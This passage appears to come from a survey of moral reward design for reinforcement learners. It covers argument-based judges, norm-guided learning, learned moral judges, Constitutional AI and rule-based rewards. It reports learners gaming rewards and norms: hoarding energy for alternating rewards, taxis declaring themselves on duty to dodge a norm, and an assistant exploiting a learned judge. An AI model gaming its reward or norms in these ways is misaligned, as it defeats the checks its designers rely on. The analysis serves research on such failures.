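Suppose a judge uses the simple formula and has only one argument, the pro "the learner gave energy away". Hoarding triggers no argument and earns 0.5, while giving earns 1. A learner that takes one step of each averages 0.75, compared with 0.5 for a learner that does neither, so hoarding is worthwhile.

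The designers now add a neutral argument, "the learner hoarded energy at the previous step", which attacks the pro argument. When the learner gives away hoarded energy, both arguments apply. Nothing attacks the new argument, so the judge accepts it and discards the pro.

| Conduct over two steps | Average reward before | Average reward after |
|---|---|---|
| Hoard, then give | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Neither hoard nor give | 0.5 | 0.5 |
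| Do nothing, then give energy that it did not hoard | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Hoarding no longer brings a reward, while the reward for ordinary generosity is unchanged. The designers could also punish hoarding by marking the new argument as a con.

The list of arguments also helps people discover the problem. A reward that alternates between 0.2 and 0.8 looks odd, but the numbers alone don't show why it alternates. If the log records "stored too much energy" at every low reward and "gave a lot of energy" at every high one, the trick is fairly obvious.

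However, the repair covers only the trick the designers had in mind. A learner could hoard, wait for one step and then give. The new argument would not apply, and the three steps would earn 0.5, 0.5 and 1, an average of 0.67. The designers would need an argument about a longer period, and the judge would need a record of that period, but AJAR's standard description of the situation contains only the latest actions and their consequences. An engineer could also add the same condition to a formula, so the repair doesn't require arguments. If arguments have an advantage, it is that people find the problem sooner and can fix it without changing the rest of the reward.

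### Merging the judges' numbers

Chaput compared three ways of aggregating the judges' results.

The average is the most familiar method, but it lets a high score on one value make up for a low score on another. The minimum prevents this by giving the learner only the lowest score. A learner that scores 1 for inclusiveness and 0.2 for sustainability receives 0.2 and has to improve on sustainability to earn more. Chaput connects the minimum to an Aristotelian principle of choosing the action whose worst consequence is least immoral.

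The minimum can get stuck, though. Suppose a badly designed set of arguments never allows more than 0.2 for one value. As long as the other scores are higher, the learner receives 0.2 whatever it does, even if it becomes more generous or more frugal.

To get around this, Chaput proposed a weighted random draw. The program picks one judge at random and passes on that judge's score, and a judge is more likely to be picked if its score is low. The probability of picking judge j, whose score is fⱼ, is

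P(j) = (1 − fⱼ) ÷ (the sum of 1 − f over all judges)

With scores of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, the probabilities are 75%, 17% and 8%, so the learner mostly gets feedback on its weakest value but sometimes on the others.

The draw has a side effect that Chaput's description omits. Suppose one judge is stuck at 0.2 while the learner improves on a second value. The table shows the learner's expected reward, calculated for each of the three methods.

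| Score on the second value | Average | Minimum | Weighted random draw (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.34 |
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.2 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Under the random draw, the expected reward rises at first and then falls. A judge with a high score is rarely picked, so a learner that does very well on the second value is rarely rewarded for it. In this example, a learner that maximises its reward would stop improving at around 0.7, so the draw solves the problem of the stuck judge only for mediocre conduct.

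Chaput suggests that a "meta-judge" could eventually decide how much weight each verdict gets, perhaps based on the learner's history. He also mentions methods from social choice theory that rank the values. Someone would have to set the ranking, and users who set it for their own learners might be able to switch off a value they found inconvenient.

### What the smart-grid experiments measured

The simulations used a small grid with 20 households, 5 offices and a school, and a medium grid with 80 households, 20 offices and a school. Every building had its own learner, which used Q-SOM or Q-DSOM, two versions of Q-learning that group continuous readings and amounts of energy into a limited number of states and actions. Chaput ran each scenario ten times.

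In some scenarios all four judges were active throughout. In others he switched them on one at a time, or began with all four and switched them off until only the affordability judge was left. With LAJIMA, he also tested each judge on its own. A scenario's score was the average reward of all the learners at the end of the simulation.

With LAJIMA, learners scored nearly 1 when the only judge was for affordability or security of supply, but about 0.5 for inclusiveness. Population size made no statistically significant difference (p = 0.74), which Chaput takes as a sign that the method scales. This is weak evidence, because a test can miss a real difference. With AJAR, every combination of counting formula, aggregation method and scenario scored above 0.9.

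These scores are the judges' own rewards. They show that agents can learn from rewards that come from rules and arguments, which was in doubt because such rewards change in steps. They don't show that the agents behaved better than they would have under a formula. Chaput trained agents on formulas in an earlier experiment, but those formulas measured different things, so the two sets of scores aren't comparable. He describes the work as a proof of concept and did not tune the learning algorithms for the new rewards or compare them with competing algorithms.

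The scores are hard to compare even within AJAR. The simple, graded and offset formulas seemed to do slightly better than the others, but some of the gap could come from their scales. The graded formula gives a higher number than the difference formula for any conduct short of perfect, and the offset formula never gives a lower number than the simple one. The meaning of a score also depends on how the judges' rewards are combined. A reward of 0.9 under the minimum means that all four judges gave at least 0.9, while under the average three could have given 1 and the fourth 0.6.

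The experiments in which judges left have a similar problem. After the inclusiveness judge had gone, its ratings no longer affected the reward, so a high final score could not show whether learners still took their neighbours' comfort into account. Measuring this would help show whether a learner keeps a value or only responds to the judge that enforces it.

In *Synthesis, discussion, and perspectives*, the last chapter of his thesis, Chaput says that LAJIMA's results in particular "could have been better" and that its rules were perhaps too naive. He also notes that he and his colleagues chose all the values and rules themselves, although he believes that users, philosophers and other affected people should take part. He proposes field experiments to find out whether people approve of the learners' decisions. One example is a comparative moral Turing test, in which evaluators read descriptions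 of what a human and a machine did and say whether one seems less moral.

### Improvements that earn nothing

The main weakness that Chaput concedes is coarse feedback. Suppose a judge approves of a learner's consumption only if it is no more than 10% above the average. A learner that goes from 20% above the average to 12% has improved, but it still gets no approval, so the reward doesn't encourage it to continue in that direction. The reward changes only if the learner happens to try an action that brings it to 10% or less.

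A formula can avoid this, for example by subtracting a point for every unit of consumption above 110% of the average. If the average were 100 units, a learner would lose 10 points for consuming 120 units but only 2 for consuming 112. Cutting its consumption from 120 to 112 would therefore raise its reward by 8 points, signaling that the change was an improvement.

AJAR can make the steps smaller by using several thresholds, as in Chaput's example of separate arguments for consumption 10%, 20% and 30% above the average. If these are the judge's only arguments, and all are cons, the graded formula gives a learner 0.17 when it consumes 27% more than the average, 0.33 when it consumes 12% more and 0.5 when it is below 10%. The simple formula gives 0, 0 and 0.5, so the extra thresholds don't help with that formula. Designers therefore have to choose the arguments and the counting formula together,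 which makes it harder to evaluate a set of arguments just by reading it.

Chaput suggests fuzzy logic or weighted arguments as remedies. In a weighted system, an attack could weaken an argument without defeating it, and the judge could give partial credit. He also accepts that some goals are easier to write as formulas, such as keeping production and consumption in balance. The original model did not support them, but he sees no technical obstacle to aggregating formulas and judges.

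### Whether outsiders can read the judges

Much of the case for judging agents depends on people outside AI being able to understand them, which Chaput did not test in his thesis. Experience with MYCIN, a well-known medical expert system, gives some reason for doubt. It used rules similar to LAJIMA's and could list the ones behind its conclusions, but doctors still found it difficult to understand and to extend with their own knowledge. Chaput expects graphs of arguments to be easier to understand, because people can see at a glance which arguments attack which. This is plausible for three arguments, but less obvious for a full set with several thresholds and exceptions.

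*Vers l'explication du comportement d'agents IA éthiquement alignés* (Chaput, 2026), a presentation from January, describes a new project to improve AJAR and explain its rewards. An internship in 2026 was to design a reward that gives arguments degrees of acceptance, which might make the feedback less coarse. Another in 2027 is to develop explanations as a dialogue and design an experiment to test whether non-specialists understand AJAR's moral judgments.

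The project uses a simulated garden, where learners plant flowers and sell them for money. The flowers also absorb pollution and support biodiversity. The team uses some of the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals as stand-ins for moral values because the goals are already defined. At the time of the presentation, the garden still used ordinary formulas, including a standard index of biodiversity.

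### One reward for each value

Chaput next stopped merging the judges' numbers. *Identifying and addressing dilemmas with contextualized user preferences*, the following chapter of his thesis, points out that every aggregation method gives the same reward to some very different actions. Scores of 0.5 and 0.5 have the same average as 1 and 0. A learner that receives only the average can't distinguish a compromise from an action that sacrifices one value for the other, and it may choose between them at random.

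In Chaput's new design, the learner receives one reward per value and keeps a separate estimate for each. It first trains by exploring widely and trying the available actions in each situation about equally often, so that later comparisons between them are fair. It explores in five ways, one that gives the four values equal weight and four that each concentrate on a single value.

After training, the learner looks for the Pareto front, the set of actions that no other action beats. An action beats another if it is at least as good on every value and better on at least one. Chaput first wanted to call a situation a dilemma whenever the front contained more than one action, but every situation met that definition. One reason is that a tiny advantage on one value is enough to keep a bad action on the front. For example, an action that scores 0.9 on all four values does not beat one that scores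 0.900001 on the first and 0 on the others.

Chaput lets each user set a threshold for every value as a percentage of the best result possible, because an estimate of 6 is good if perfect conduct would have earned 7 but poor if it would have earned 11. The situation is a dilemma if no action on the front reaches all the thresholds. The learner then prompts the user to choose an action and to specify the circumstances in which that choice should apply again, such as certain hours or levels of comfort. He calls these circumstances a context. A user might put affordability first during the day and comfort first at night.

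Users don't have to put numerical weights on their values. *Learning to identify and settle dilemmas through contextual user preferences*, the published version, criticises such weights as often hard to understand and insensitive to context. The learner also asks less often as it collects more answers. Chaput tried it with himself as the only user, and in 10,000 steps he had to answer 42 times, mostly in the first 50 steps. The program removed nearly identical options, which reduced the choice from 8–25 actions to 2–6. All 10,000 steps counted as dilemmas, probably because he had set the thresholds too high. The trial shows that the method can reuse a person's answers, but not that ordinary users would manage it, because Chaput was an expert testing his own interface.

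Thresholds that are too low cause a different problem. If at least one action meets every threshold, the learner takes the acceptable action with the highest total across the values, without consulting the user. This brings back the aggregation that the design was supposed to avoid, and the user doesn't see it. Chaput therefore prefers high thresholds. He also worries that users who know what the system can achieve might lower their moral expectations to match.

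The design also gives up some of the flexibility that was a main reason for having judges. The learner's actions stay fixed after training, so it can't adapt if designers change a judge later. They would have to retrain it or find a way for it to keep learning while in use.

### From values to norms

In his thesis, Alcaraz criticises AJAR for treating moral verdicts as rewards that a learner can trade off against its task. He accepts this for values, where compromises are normal, but not for norms such as traffic laws, which people have to follow whether or not they benefit. He also considers AJAR's aggregation largely arbitrary and objects that each value has only one judge, so AJAR never weighs different views of the same value against each other.

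His alternative, π-NoCCHIO, combines AJAR with two other systems. One is Jiminy, an advisor developed by Liao and colleagues. It represents each stakeholder group by an "avatar", a set of rules that reflects the group's views. In a smart home, the groups might be the family, the manufacturer and the legal system. Jiminy first checks whether the groups' arguments already settle which actions are permissible. If not, it combines their norms and knowledge. If that also fails, it decides which group takes priority.

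Alcaraz values this way of handling disagreement but sees several drawbacks. Jiminy requires a lot of computation and hand-written knowledge, and it approves actions beforehand without looking at their consequences. Groups also have to disclose all their arguments, and a manufacturer might supply very few to avoid revealing how its product works.

The learner's design comes from Neufeld's norm-guided reinforcement learning. Neufeld's system uses rules to interpret raw facts. For example, leaving a shop with an unpaid item counts as stealing. It then counts violations and reports them to the learner separately from the task reward. The learner keeps one table of expected rewards and another of expected violations. It rules out actions with too many expected violations, then chooses the remaining action with the highest expected reward. If every action exceeds the limit, it considers only those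 with the fewest expected violations.

Suppose the limit is zero. A shortcut has an expected reward of 9 and one expected violation, while a detour has an expected reward of 7 and none. The learner takes the detour, and would do so even if the shortcut's expected reward were 9,000. With a penalty of 12 points per violation instead, it would take the shortcut whenever the extra reward exceeded 12. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues proved that a large enough weight on ethical rewards prevents this, but only in finite environments where an ethical policy exists. Alcaraz is concerned about tasks whose rewards have no upper bound, where no fixed penalty is certain to be large enough.

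After the learner acts in π-NoCCHIO, avatars like Jiminy's debate whether a norm applies. Alcaraz's example is a norm against stopping on the road. The taxi company's avatar argues that taxis are an exception, but withdraws the exception if the taxi is off duty. The police's avatar rejects the exception if there is a parking space nearby or the road is high-speed.

If a taxi on duty stops on an ordinary street with nowhere to park, nothing defeats the exception, so the exception defeats the norm and the judge reports no violation. If there is a parking space nearby, the police's argument defeats the exception, so the norm stands and the judge returns −1. The judge does this for each norm and adds up the results.

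When two arguments attack each other, a ranking of the stakeholders can decide between them. If the norm's status is still undecided, the judge treats the norm as not applying, so the learner is not penalised. This choice matters in a system meant to enforce obligations, because it settles the hardest disagreements in the learner's favour. Alcaraz also allows a human operator to switch some norms on or off after training, but recommends excluding the most sensitive ones because an attacker could use the same controls.

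The thesis adds a method called ARIA, which extracts exceptions to norms from data on behaviour so that designers don't have to write them all by hand. Alcaraz evaluated each part separately, training two variants of the π-NoCCHIO learner in a simulated taxi environment and testing ARIA's accuracy on standard classification datasets.

His work on these systems also raised a problem he calls norm avoidance, in which a learner games the norms much as it might game a reward. For example, if the taxi norm makes an exception for taxis on duty, a taxi could switch itself to "on duty" in order to stop, without intending to pick anyone up. It would commit no violation, and its count of expected violations would stay at zero. Keeping violations separate from rewards doesn't help here, because the learner is not trading one for the other.

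Alcaraz considers Neufeld's learner particularly prone to this. He argues against relying on designers to write better norms, because conceptual flaws have often gone unnoticed in computer science. He tested several countermeasures in small environments that varied in whether the learner or something else created the exception, and whether a fully compliant route to the goal existed. A countermeasure has to stop learners from creating exceptions for their own benefit without also blocking legitimate ones, such as when a taxi really is starting its shift. He says the thesis only partly solves this problem.

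## The case for a learned judge

Every judge in Chaput's and Alcaraz's systems starts from named facts, such as "storage(0.27)" or "the taxi is off duty". Somebody has to decide beforehand which facts matter and write code to extract them. This is manageable in a smart grid, where an action is six numbers, but much harder when the action is a sentence, because nobody can list all the sentences that describe a theft.

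A learned judge can take the sentence itself as input. A language model is trained on a great deal of human writing about right and wrong, so it can judge a case that nobody listed, at any step of training. *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making* (Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan, 2025) proposes using a language model for dilemmas that designers did not foresee, when human raters are unavailable or too slow.

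### An artificial conscience for text games

*What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika et al., 2021) tested an early version of this idea on 25 text adventures from the 1980s. The player types commands, and the game replies with text and awards points for progress. These points are a poor moral guide, since 17.2% of the actions that earned them in walkthroughs by expert players were immoral.

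A group of students spent six months reading the games' source code and marking every morally relevant event. They rated each event's severity from 1 to 3, with theft at 2 and murder at 3. The researchers used these marks to evaluate the learners, whose moral feedback came from a separate judge.

The judge was RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019 that the researchers had trained further on everyday scenarios with moral labels. For each action the learner considers, a program writes a short sentence such as "I take lamp." and the judge returns a score for how immoral it is. If the score f(a) is above a threshold τ, the program lowers the learner's estimate of that action's value:

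Q′(c, a) = Q(c, a) − 10 if f(a) > τ
Q′(c, a) = Q(c, a) otherwise

Here c is the text of the game so far. If the learner estimates 4 for stealing a lamp and 3 for walking on, a flag on stealing lowers the 4 to −6, and the learner walks on. The subtraction is large enough to ban most flagged actions. This method is called policy shaping because it changes the learner's choices directly. A penalty in the reward works only after the learner has tried a bad action and received the penalty, while the conscience reduced immoral actions from the start of training.

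The researchers also tried using the judge as an ordinary reward penalty of 0.5 and replacing it with a perfect judge that read the students' marks. Immorality in the table is the total severity of harm to others per episode.

| Judge | How it acts | Immorality | Game completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Trained model | Policy shaping | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Trained model | Reward penalty | 2.15 | 3.68% |
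| Students' marks | Policy shaping | 0.13 | 3.52% |
| Students' marks | Reward penalty | 1.26 | 3.64% |

The conscience reduced immorality by 39% with almost no loss of game progress. (The paper's text gives 64%, but its table doesn't support that.) About half of the total reduction came from two games, Starcross and Moonmist. Across the other 23, immorality fell by about a quarter, though it rose in three of them.

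These learners gave up few points to behave well, but on average none of them got through even 4% of the games. The expert walkthroughs, which finish the games, have an immorality of 14.12, so a learner good enough to get that far might have to give up many more points to do so morally.

The gap between 1.90 and 0.13 shows how much the judge's errors mattered. The judge was right only 63.4% of the time on a hard test of everyday moral questions. It also read the action without the circumstances, so it could not tell whether the lamp belonged to somebody. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a reward penalty has an advantage here because the program computes it after the action's consequences are known.

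They also swapped in a model trained to predict how pleasant a situation is, as a utilitarian might judge it. Total immorality was higher, at 2.44, but the worst kind of harm fell from 0.054 to 0.040. Learned judges can therefore differ in which wrongs they detect well, depending on the labels used to train them.

### Applying the judge after training

In 2023, Pan and colleagues extended the artificial conscience with MACHIAVELLI, a collection of 134 text games with labels for lying, killing, power-seeking and other conduct. Their judge separately predicted immorality, harm to others' well-being and power-seeking. As before, it lowered the learner's estimates during training, so changing the standard meant retraining the learner.

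Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, avoid this by leaving the trained agent alone and applying the judge whenever it acts. They trained one small classifier for each kind of conduct, using labelled scenes from other games. On average, the classifiers were right 88.8% of the time and caught 89.6% of the cases they were supposed to catch. The final probability of each action is a mixture:

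π(a) = (1 − α) × P_agent(a) + α × P_classifier(a)

The agent's part is based on its estimates of future game points. The classifier's part gives high probability to actions that don't seem to involve the chosen type of wrongdoing. With α = 0, the agent plays as it was trained, and with α = 1, the classifier alone determines its actions.

Suppose the agent would kill a guard with probability 0.9 and sneak past with probability 0.1, while the classifier assigns those actions probabilities of 0.05 and 0.95. With an even mixture (α = 0.5), the probability of killing is still 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.475, unlike under the near-ban in Jiminy Cricket.

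The researchers compared the methods on ten games. The table gives points as a percentage of the maximum, and the other columns are scaled so that the figure for a player who moves at random is 100. The researchers steered the two mixtures against one kind of conduct at a time. Each mixture's figure for killing comes from the version steered against killing, and its figure for all violations is an average over its versions.

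| Agent | Points | All violations | Killing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random player | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points only | 29.7 | 162 | 162 |
| Conscience during training | 27.7 | 106 | 102 |
| Mixture, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 | 101 |
| Classifier alone, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 | 50 |
| True labels alone | 13.1 | 82 | 30 |

Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that their method outperforms the conscience on ethical behaviour. The even mixture does have slightly fewer violations, but it loses 47% of the original agent's points, compared with 7% for the conscience. It scores only 3.6 points more than a random player, with the same number of violations. Better classifiers would not solve this, because an agent that chooses purely to avoid one kind of wrong has no reason to make progress in the game. Even an agent guided only by the true labels scores just 13.1.

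The method is more useful against a single kind of conduct. Steering fully against killing cut it to half the level seen in random play, and the conscience did not come close to that result. But suppressing one wrong can encourage another. Deception tended to rise when killing fell, and vice versa, probably because lying is often the alternative to violence in the games.

A learned judge is attractive mainly because the operator can change its standard without retraining anything, which can make the agent's conduct better or worse. Deception, killing and intended harm rose almost to the levels of the agent trained only for points when the researchers steered conscience-trained agents towards bad conduct. They present this steering as a useful way to correct mistaken values, but it also lets anyone who controls the classifiers undo much of the moral training.

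### From written principles to a reward

Classifiers like these need thousands of labelled examples of the conduct they judge. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced the human labels for harmful answers with a short list of principles and a language model to apply them. The researchers, at the AI company Anthropic, first had an assistant criticise and rewrite its own harmful answers, and trained a model on the rewritten versions. They then used reinforcement learning:

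1. The model writes two answers to a prompt that invites harm.
2. A second language model, the feedback model, reads both answers and one of 16 principles, drawn at random. One principle asks which answer "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".
3. A program reads off the probabilities that the feedback model assigns to each choice and rescales them to add up to 1. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 become 0.75 and 0.25.
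4. The researchers train a preference model on 182,831 of these comparisons, together with 135,296 human comparisons of how helpful answers are. It learns to give any single answer a score.
5. That score is the reward for further training.

The fourth step turns comparisons into numbers. Preference models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry formula, which relates the scores of two answers to the probability that a judge prefers the first:

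P(A preferred to B) = e^(score of A) ÷ (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

The scores have to differ by about 1.1 to match a preference of 75% and by 4.6 to match a preference of 99%, so an overconfident judge produces much larger rewards.

Bai and colleagues had this problem when they let the feedback model reason step by step before choosing. Its reasoning usually committed it to one answer, which pushed the probabilities close to 0 or 1, and the trained assistant's responses became more extreme. The researchers got better results by limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. Under the formula, this limits the score difference in any one comparison to about 0.4. They did not need the limit when the feedback model answered directly, because its probabilities were already fairly accurate.

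Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful than assistants trained on human feedback, and about as helpful. It also explained its objections to harmful requests, while the earlier assistants tended to refuse with a stock phrase. But the comparison is somewhat biased towards the new method, because the researchers told the crowdworkers to prefer answers that gave reasons, while the raters who trained the earlier assistants had often rewarded evasive answers. Part of the difference may be due to better instructions, which human raters could have followed too.

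Too much training on the preference model made the assistant scold users or add stock reassurances to most answers, an early sign that a learner can exploit a learned judge. The researchers rewrote some of the principles to discourage accusatory answers, which seemed to help. Rewriting a principle is similar to adding an argument to one of Chaput's judges, but its effect is harder to check in advance. A reader can work out how a new argument changes AJAR's reward, while the effect of a rewritten principle depends on how the feedback model interprets it and what the preference model learns from the resulting feedback.

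Constitutional AI therefore uses a trained model to apply written standards. Its supporters consider this better than ordinary human feedback, where the standard is implicit in tens of thousands of labels that nobody can summarise. Researchers can also use the method to teach a particular moral theory. Duarte-Vasquez, Thapa and colleagues use language models to state preferences according to different ethical theories, then train a reward model on those preferences.

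### A judge that hears both sides

Some decisions depend on more information than a human judge can take in. In *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making*, Sukovic and Radanovic (2024) address this with a debate, rewarding the learner when its decision is easier to justify than an alternative. They tested the method on hospital records of 18,585 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The learner chooses from 25 combinations of doses of intravenous fluid and blood-pressure medication.

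For each decision, a second policy, trained only on patient outcomes, proposes an alternative. Two arguing agents then take turns revealing facts about the patient, each in support of one treatment. They reveal six of the 44 available facts, and a trained judge scores both treatments on those six alone. The debate reward is 5 if the learner's treatment wins, 0 for a tie and −5 if it loses. A weight λ between 0 and 1 mixes it with the medical reward:

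R = (1 − λ) × medical reward + λ × debate reward

The medical reward is 15 if the patient survives and −15 if the patient dies, with smaller rewards along the way for improvements in organ function. Ignoring discounting and these smaller rewards, the difference between survival and death is worth as much as the difference between winning and losing nine debates at λ = 0.25, three at λ = 0.5, and one at λ = 0.75. This wide range supports Sukovic and Radanovic's warning that designers should choose λ carefully.

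In the records, learners whose judge received less than a seventh of the 44 facts mostly performed close to those whose judge received all of them, although the gap grew as λ increased. A judge can apparently still give useful feedback with so few facts, as long as somebody selects the right ones.

The judge's accuracy depended heavily on the agents arguing before it. With six random facts, it picked the right treatment 65% of the time. When an agent chose all six in support of the right treatment, this rose to nearly 90%, but that measures the agent's persuasiveness as much as the judge's accuracy. A better test added an opponent trained to mislead the judge. The opponent cut the judge's accuracy to 38%, worse than guessing, when it faced an agent that had never practised debating, but accuracy stayed at about 85% when it faced agents trained through debate.

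In these results, "right" means consistent with the researchers' assumption that a judge would always prefer what the clinician had actually done to a treatment picked at random. They collected no human judgments of what was justified. The judge therefore learned medical custom, including any mistakes the clinicians shared. Debate made that standard easier to apply from limited information but could not improve the standard.

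### One language model, five moral theories

Each of these judges applies one standard or one set of principles, but people disagree about which moral theory is correct. *Reinforcement learning under moral uncertainty* proposed that a learner should divide its confidence among several theories, but this required trading off rewards that have no common scale. Dubey and colleagues avoid this problem by asking a language model for probabilities instead.

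The learner first trains on its task alone. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, then gets a description of the current situation and a prompt to judge as a consequentialist, a deontologist, a virtue ethicist, a care ethicist and an advocate of social justice. Under each theory, the model divides 100% of its belief among the available actions. A formula combines the five answers, and the learner's reward is the combined belief in the action it takes. The learner gets no task reward during this second stage, and it keeps doing its task only because of a penalty for drifting from its original policy.

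The formula comes from engineering, where it combines readings from several sensors. It begins by measuring how much two theories disagree:

D(m₁, m₂) = H((m₁ + m₂) / 2) − ½ H(m₁) − ½ H(m₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two sets of beliefs, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. With entropy measured in bits, D ranges from 0, if the theories agree exactly, to 1, if they put all their belief in different actions. Theories that disagree with the others get less weight, and each theory's weight also depends on how uncertain it is. Dempster's rule then combines the weighted beliefs. When the theories assign belief only to single actions, the rule multiplies their beliefs in each action and rescales the products to add up to 1.

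If all five theories give 60% to one action and 40% to another, the products are 0.6⁵ = 0.078 and 0.4⁵ = 0.010, and the combined belief in the first action is 88%. Averaging would have kept it at 60%. The increase makes sense for five independent sensors that agree, but less so here, because the five opinions come from the same language model and may share its errors.

The formula's treatment of dissent is also questionable. It was meant to take account of moral uncertainty, but it reduces a moral theory's influence because the theory is in the minority. Engineers are right to discount a sensor that disagrees with four others, since it is probably broken, but a moral theory that disagrees with four others may include something the others leave out.

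The experiments used two simple tasks. In one, a robot crosses a grid to fetch milk and should comfort crying babies on the way without waking sleeping ones. A formula that gave +1 for each crying baby and −1 for each sleeping one did best. The language model's feedback came close but was less reliable, because the model sometimes identified a sleeping baby to the right and still recommended going right. The larger GPT-4o handled a similar prompt better, so this error may matter less with current models.

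In the other task, a car should avoid collisions, stay in its lane and rescue elderly people trapped in traffic. The hand-written reward gave 400 points per rescue and 20 for each step without a lane change, and the learner rescued many people but crashed and swerved far more. The learner trained on the language model's feedback rescued fewer people but balanced the goals better, though it still crashed more than one trained only to avoid collisions. Dubey and colleagues take this as evidence that rewards are hard to set by hand. But they tested only one pair of reward values, and a designer who saw the result could lower the 400 and train again.

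Neither task tests the main argument for a learned judge. The researchers decided beforehand that babies, rescues and lane changes mattered, and scored every learner by counting them, so a formula could reward the same counts. A real test would include moral problems the designers had not thought of, and people would judge the learners' behaviour afterwards. Dubey and colleagues suggest studies with users and ethicists next, and until then recommend their method only for routine, low-stakes tasks.

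### Whose standard the learner gets

In situations the designers didn't foresee, a learned judge relies on whatever it picked up from its training data. Critics object that nobody made the resulting moral choices deliberately. Small changes in the prompt can reveal these choices. When Dubey and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to act as a "moral agent", without naming any theories, it woke more sleeping babies and comforted fewer crying ones.

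Language models also have moral leanings. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023) found that most models were uncertain when a scenario was morally ambiguous, but some clearly preferred one action, splitting about 80% to 20%. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), models were much less likely than people to express indecision, even when they could choose to flip a coin. *Dropouts in Confidence* likewise contrasts people's uncertainty about moral dilemmas with the overconfidence that earlier studies found in language models.

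Reinforcement learning can make these leanings stronger. Suppose people are evenly divided between two actions, but the judge gives the first a reward of 0.8 and the second 0.2. A learner that maximises its reward will take the first action every time, so an 80–20 leaning in the judge becomes 100–0 in the learner. It would do the same if the rewards were 0.51 and 0.49. A penalty for drifting from the original policy, like the one Dubey and colleagues use, reduces the effect but does not remove it.

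A judge may also respond more to wording than to moral content. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) describes experiments from 2022 in which Albrecht and colleagues reversed models' verdicts by rephrasing a scenario without changing anything morally relevant. The same models had outscored people on standard ethics questions. Models are much stronger now, but good scores on a fixed set of questions are still weak evidence that a judge will be consistent on the unusual cases a learner produces.

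Bai and colleagues admit that they chose their principles ad hoc, and think a wider group of people should revise them. But they argue that developers can't avoid choosing some set of principles, even if it stays hidden, so it is better to write them down. This is a good argument against relying on ordinary human feedback, but it is less convincing against a written formula, which is also explicit and leaves less to interpretation. Breaking each principle into items that a judge can check separately would leave less room for interpretation.

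Designers can also use more than one model. In *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues combine the moral judgments of several language models, give more weight to the more reliable ones, and adjust models that stray far from the consensus. This should reduce the effect of any single model's quirks, but it won't remove a bias that most of the models share. Shared biases are quite likely if the models learned from similar text, and adjusting the outliers could make them harder to notice.

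Dubey and colleagues see the language model mainly as a way to get started when human feedback is scarce. They designed their system so that several human evaluators could eventually replace the model, and designers could adjust the weights of the theories for different cultures. These options answer much of the objection about whose values the judge applies, but using human evaluators gives up the low cost and constant availability that made a learned judge attractive.

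A more modest remedy is to let the judge abstain. *Discerning What Matters* criticises tests that always require a verdict, because good moral judgment often requires admitting uncertainty or asking for more facts. But the learner still needs a number, so somebody has to choose the reward for an abstention. If it is as high as the reward for approval, the learner has no reason to avoid doubtful conduct, and if it is as low as the reward for condemnation, the learner will avoid every case on which reasonable people disagree.

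## The case for combining written rules with a learned judge

Some researchers who write fixed moral rewards also want a learned judge. In the position paper *A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) concede that rewards like theirs for the prisoner's dilemma are simple and can't adapt to users with different needs and preferences. But they also object that human feedback leaves its values implicit. They propose using both written and learned rewards after a language model's initial training. Written rewards would supply foundational values that anyone can inspect, and learned reward models would add the preferences of particular users.

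*Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) describes the weaknesses of both written constraints and learned standards. Written constraints can contradict each other and miss preferences that people hold but can't put into words. Nobody has managed to define "harm" for a robot that could end up in any situation. Learned standards need a lot of data, come with no guarantees, and are vulnerable to tampering with that data.

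Their term "hybrid" already covers a learner trained on a handwritten formula, because the learner works out for itself how to act on it. In the roadmap, part of the moral standard would also be learned.

The simplest way to join the two is a weighted sum:

R = w × written reward + (1 − w) × learned reward

For an assistant that manages a family's messages, a written rule might subtract points for sending anything without permission, while a reward model trained on the family's past choices scores tone and timing. For another family, the developers could replace the reward model and keep the written rule.

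### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

OpenAI had already built such a combination. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) wanted a chatbot to refuse harmful requests politely without refusing harmless ones. They objected that the principles in Constitutional AI leave the judge to decide what "harmful" means. Human raters also fill gaps in their instructions. For example, some of OpenAI's raters preferred answers that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help users elsewhere.

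Their method has four steps:

1. Researchers break the policy into propositions, which are yes-or-no statements such as "the response contains a short apology".
2. They write rules that rank combinations of propositions. If the policy calls for a refusal, a polite refusal ranks above a judgmental one, and both rank above an answer with forbidden content.
3. A language model checks each proposition separately, and a program turns its probabilities of answering "yes" or "no" into a probability that the proposition is true.
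4. The program multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results to the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness.

If φ stands for these probabilities, the formula is

total reward = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

The table shows three answers to a harmful request. All the numbers are invented, including the weights in brackets.

| Answer | Refuses (+2) | Judgmental (−2) | Forbidden content (−4) | Helpfulness score | Total |
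|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 2.6 |
| Judgmental refusal | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Harmful answer | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 4 | −0.2 |

The polite refusal, for example, scores 1 + 2 × 0.9 − 2 × 0.1 = 2.6. The harmful answer would rank first if helpfulness were the only criterion.

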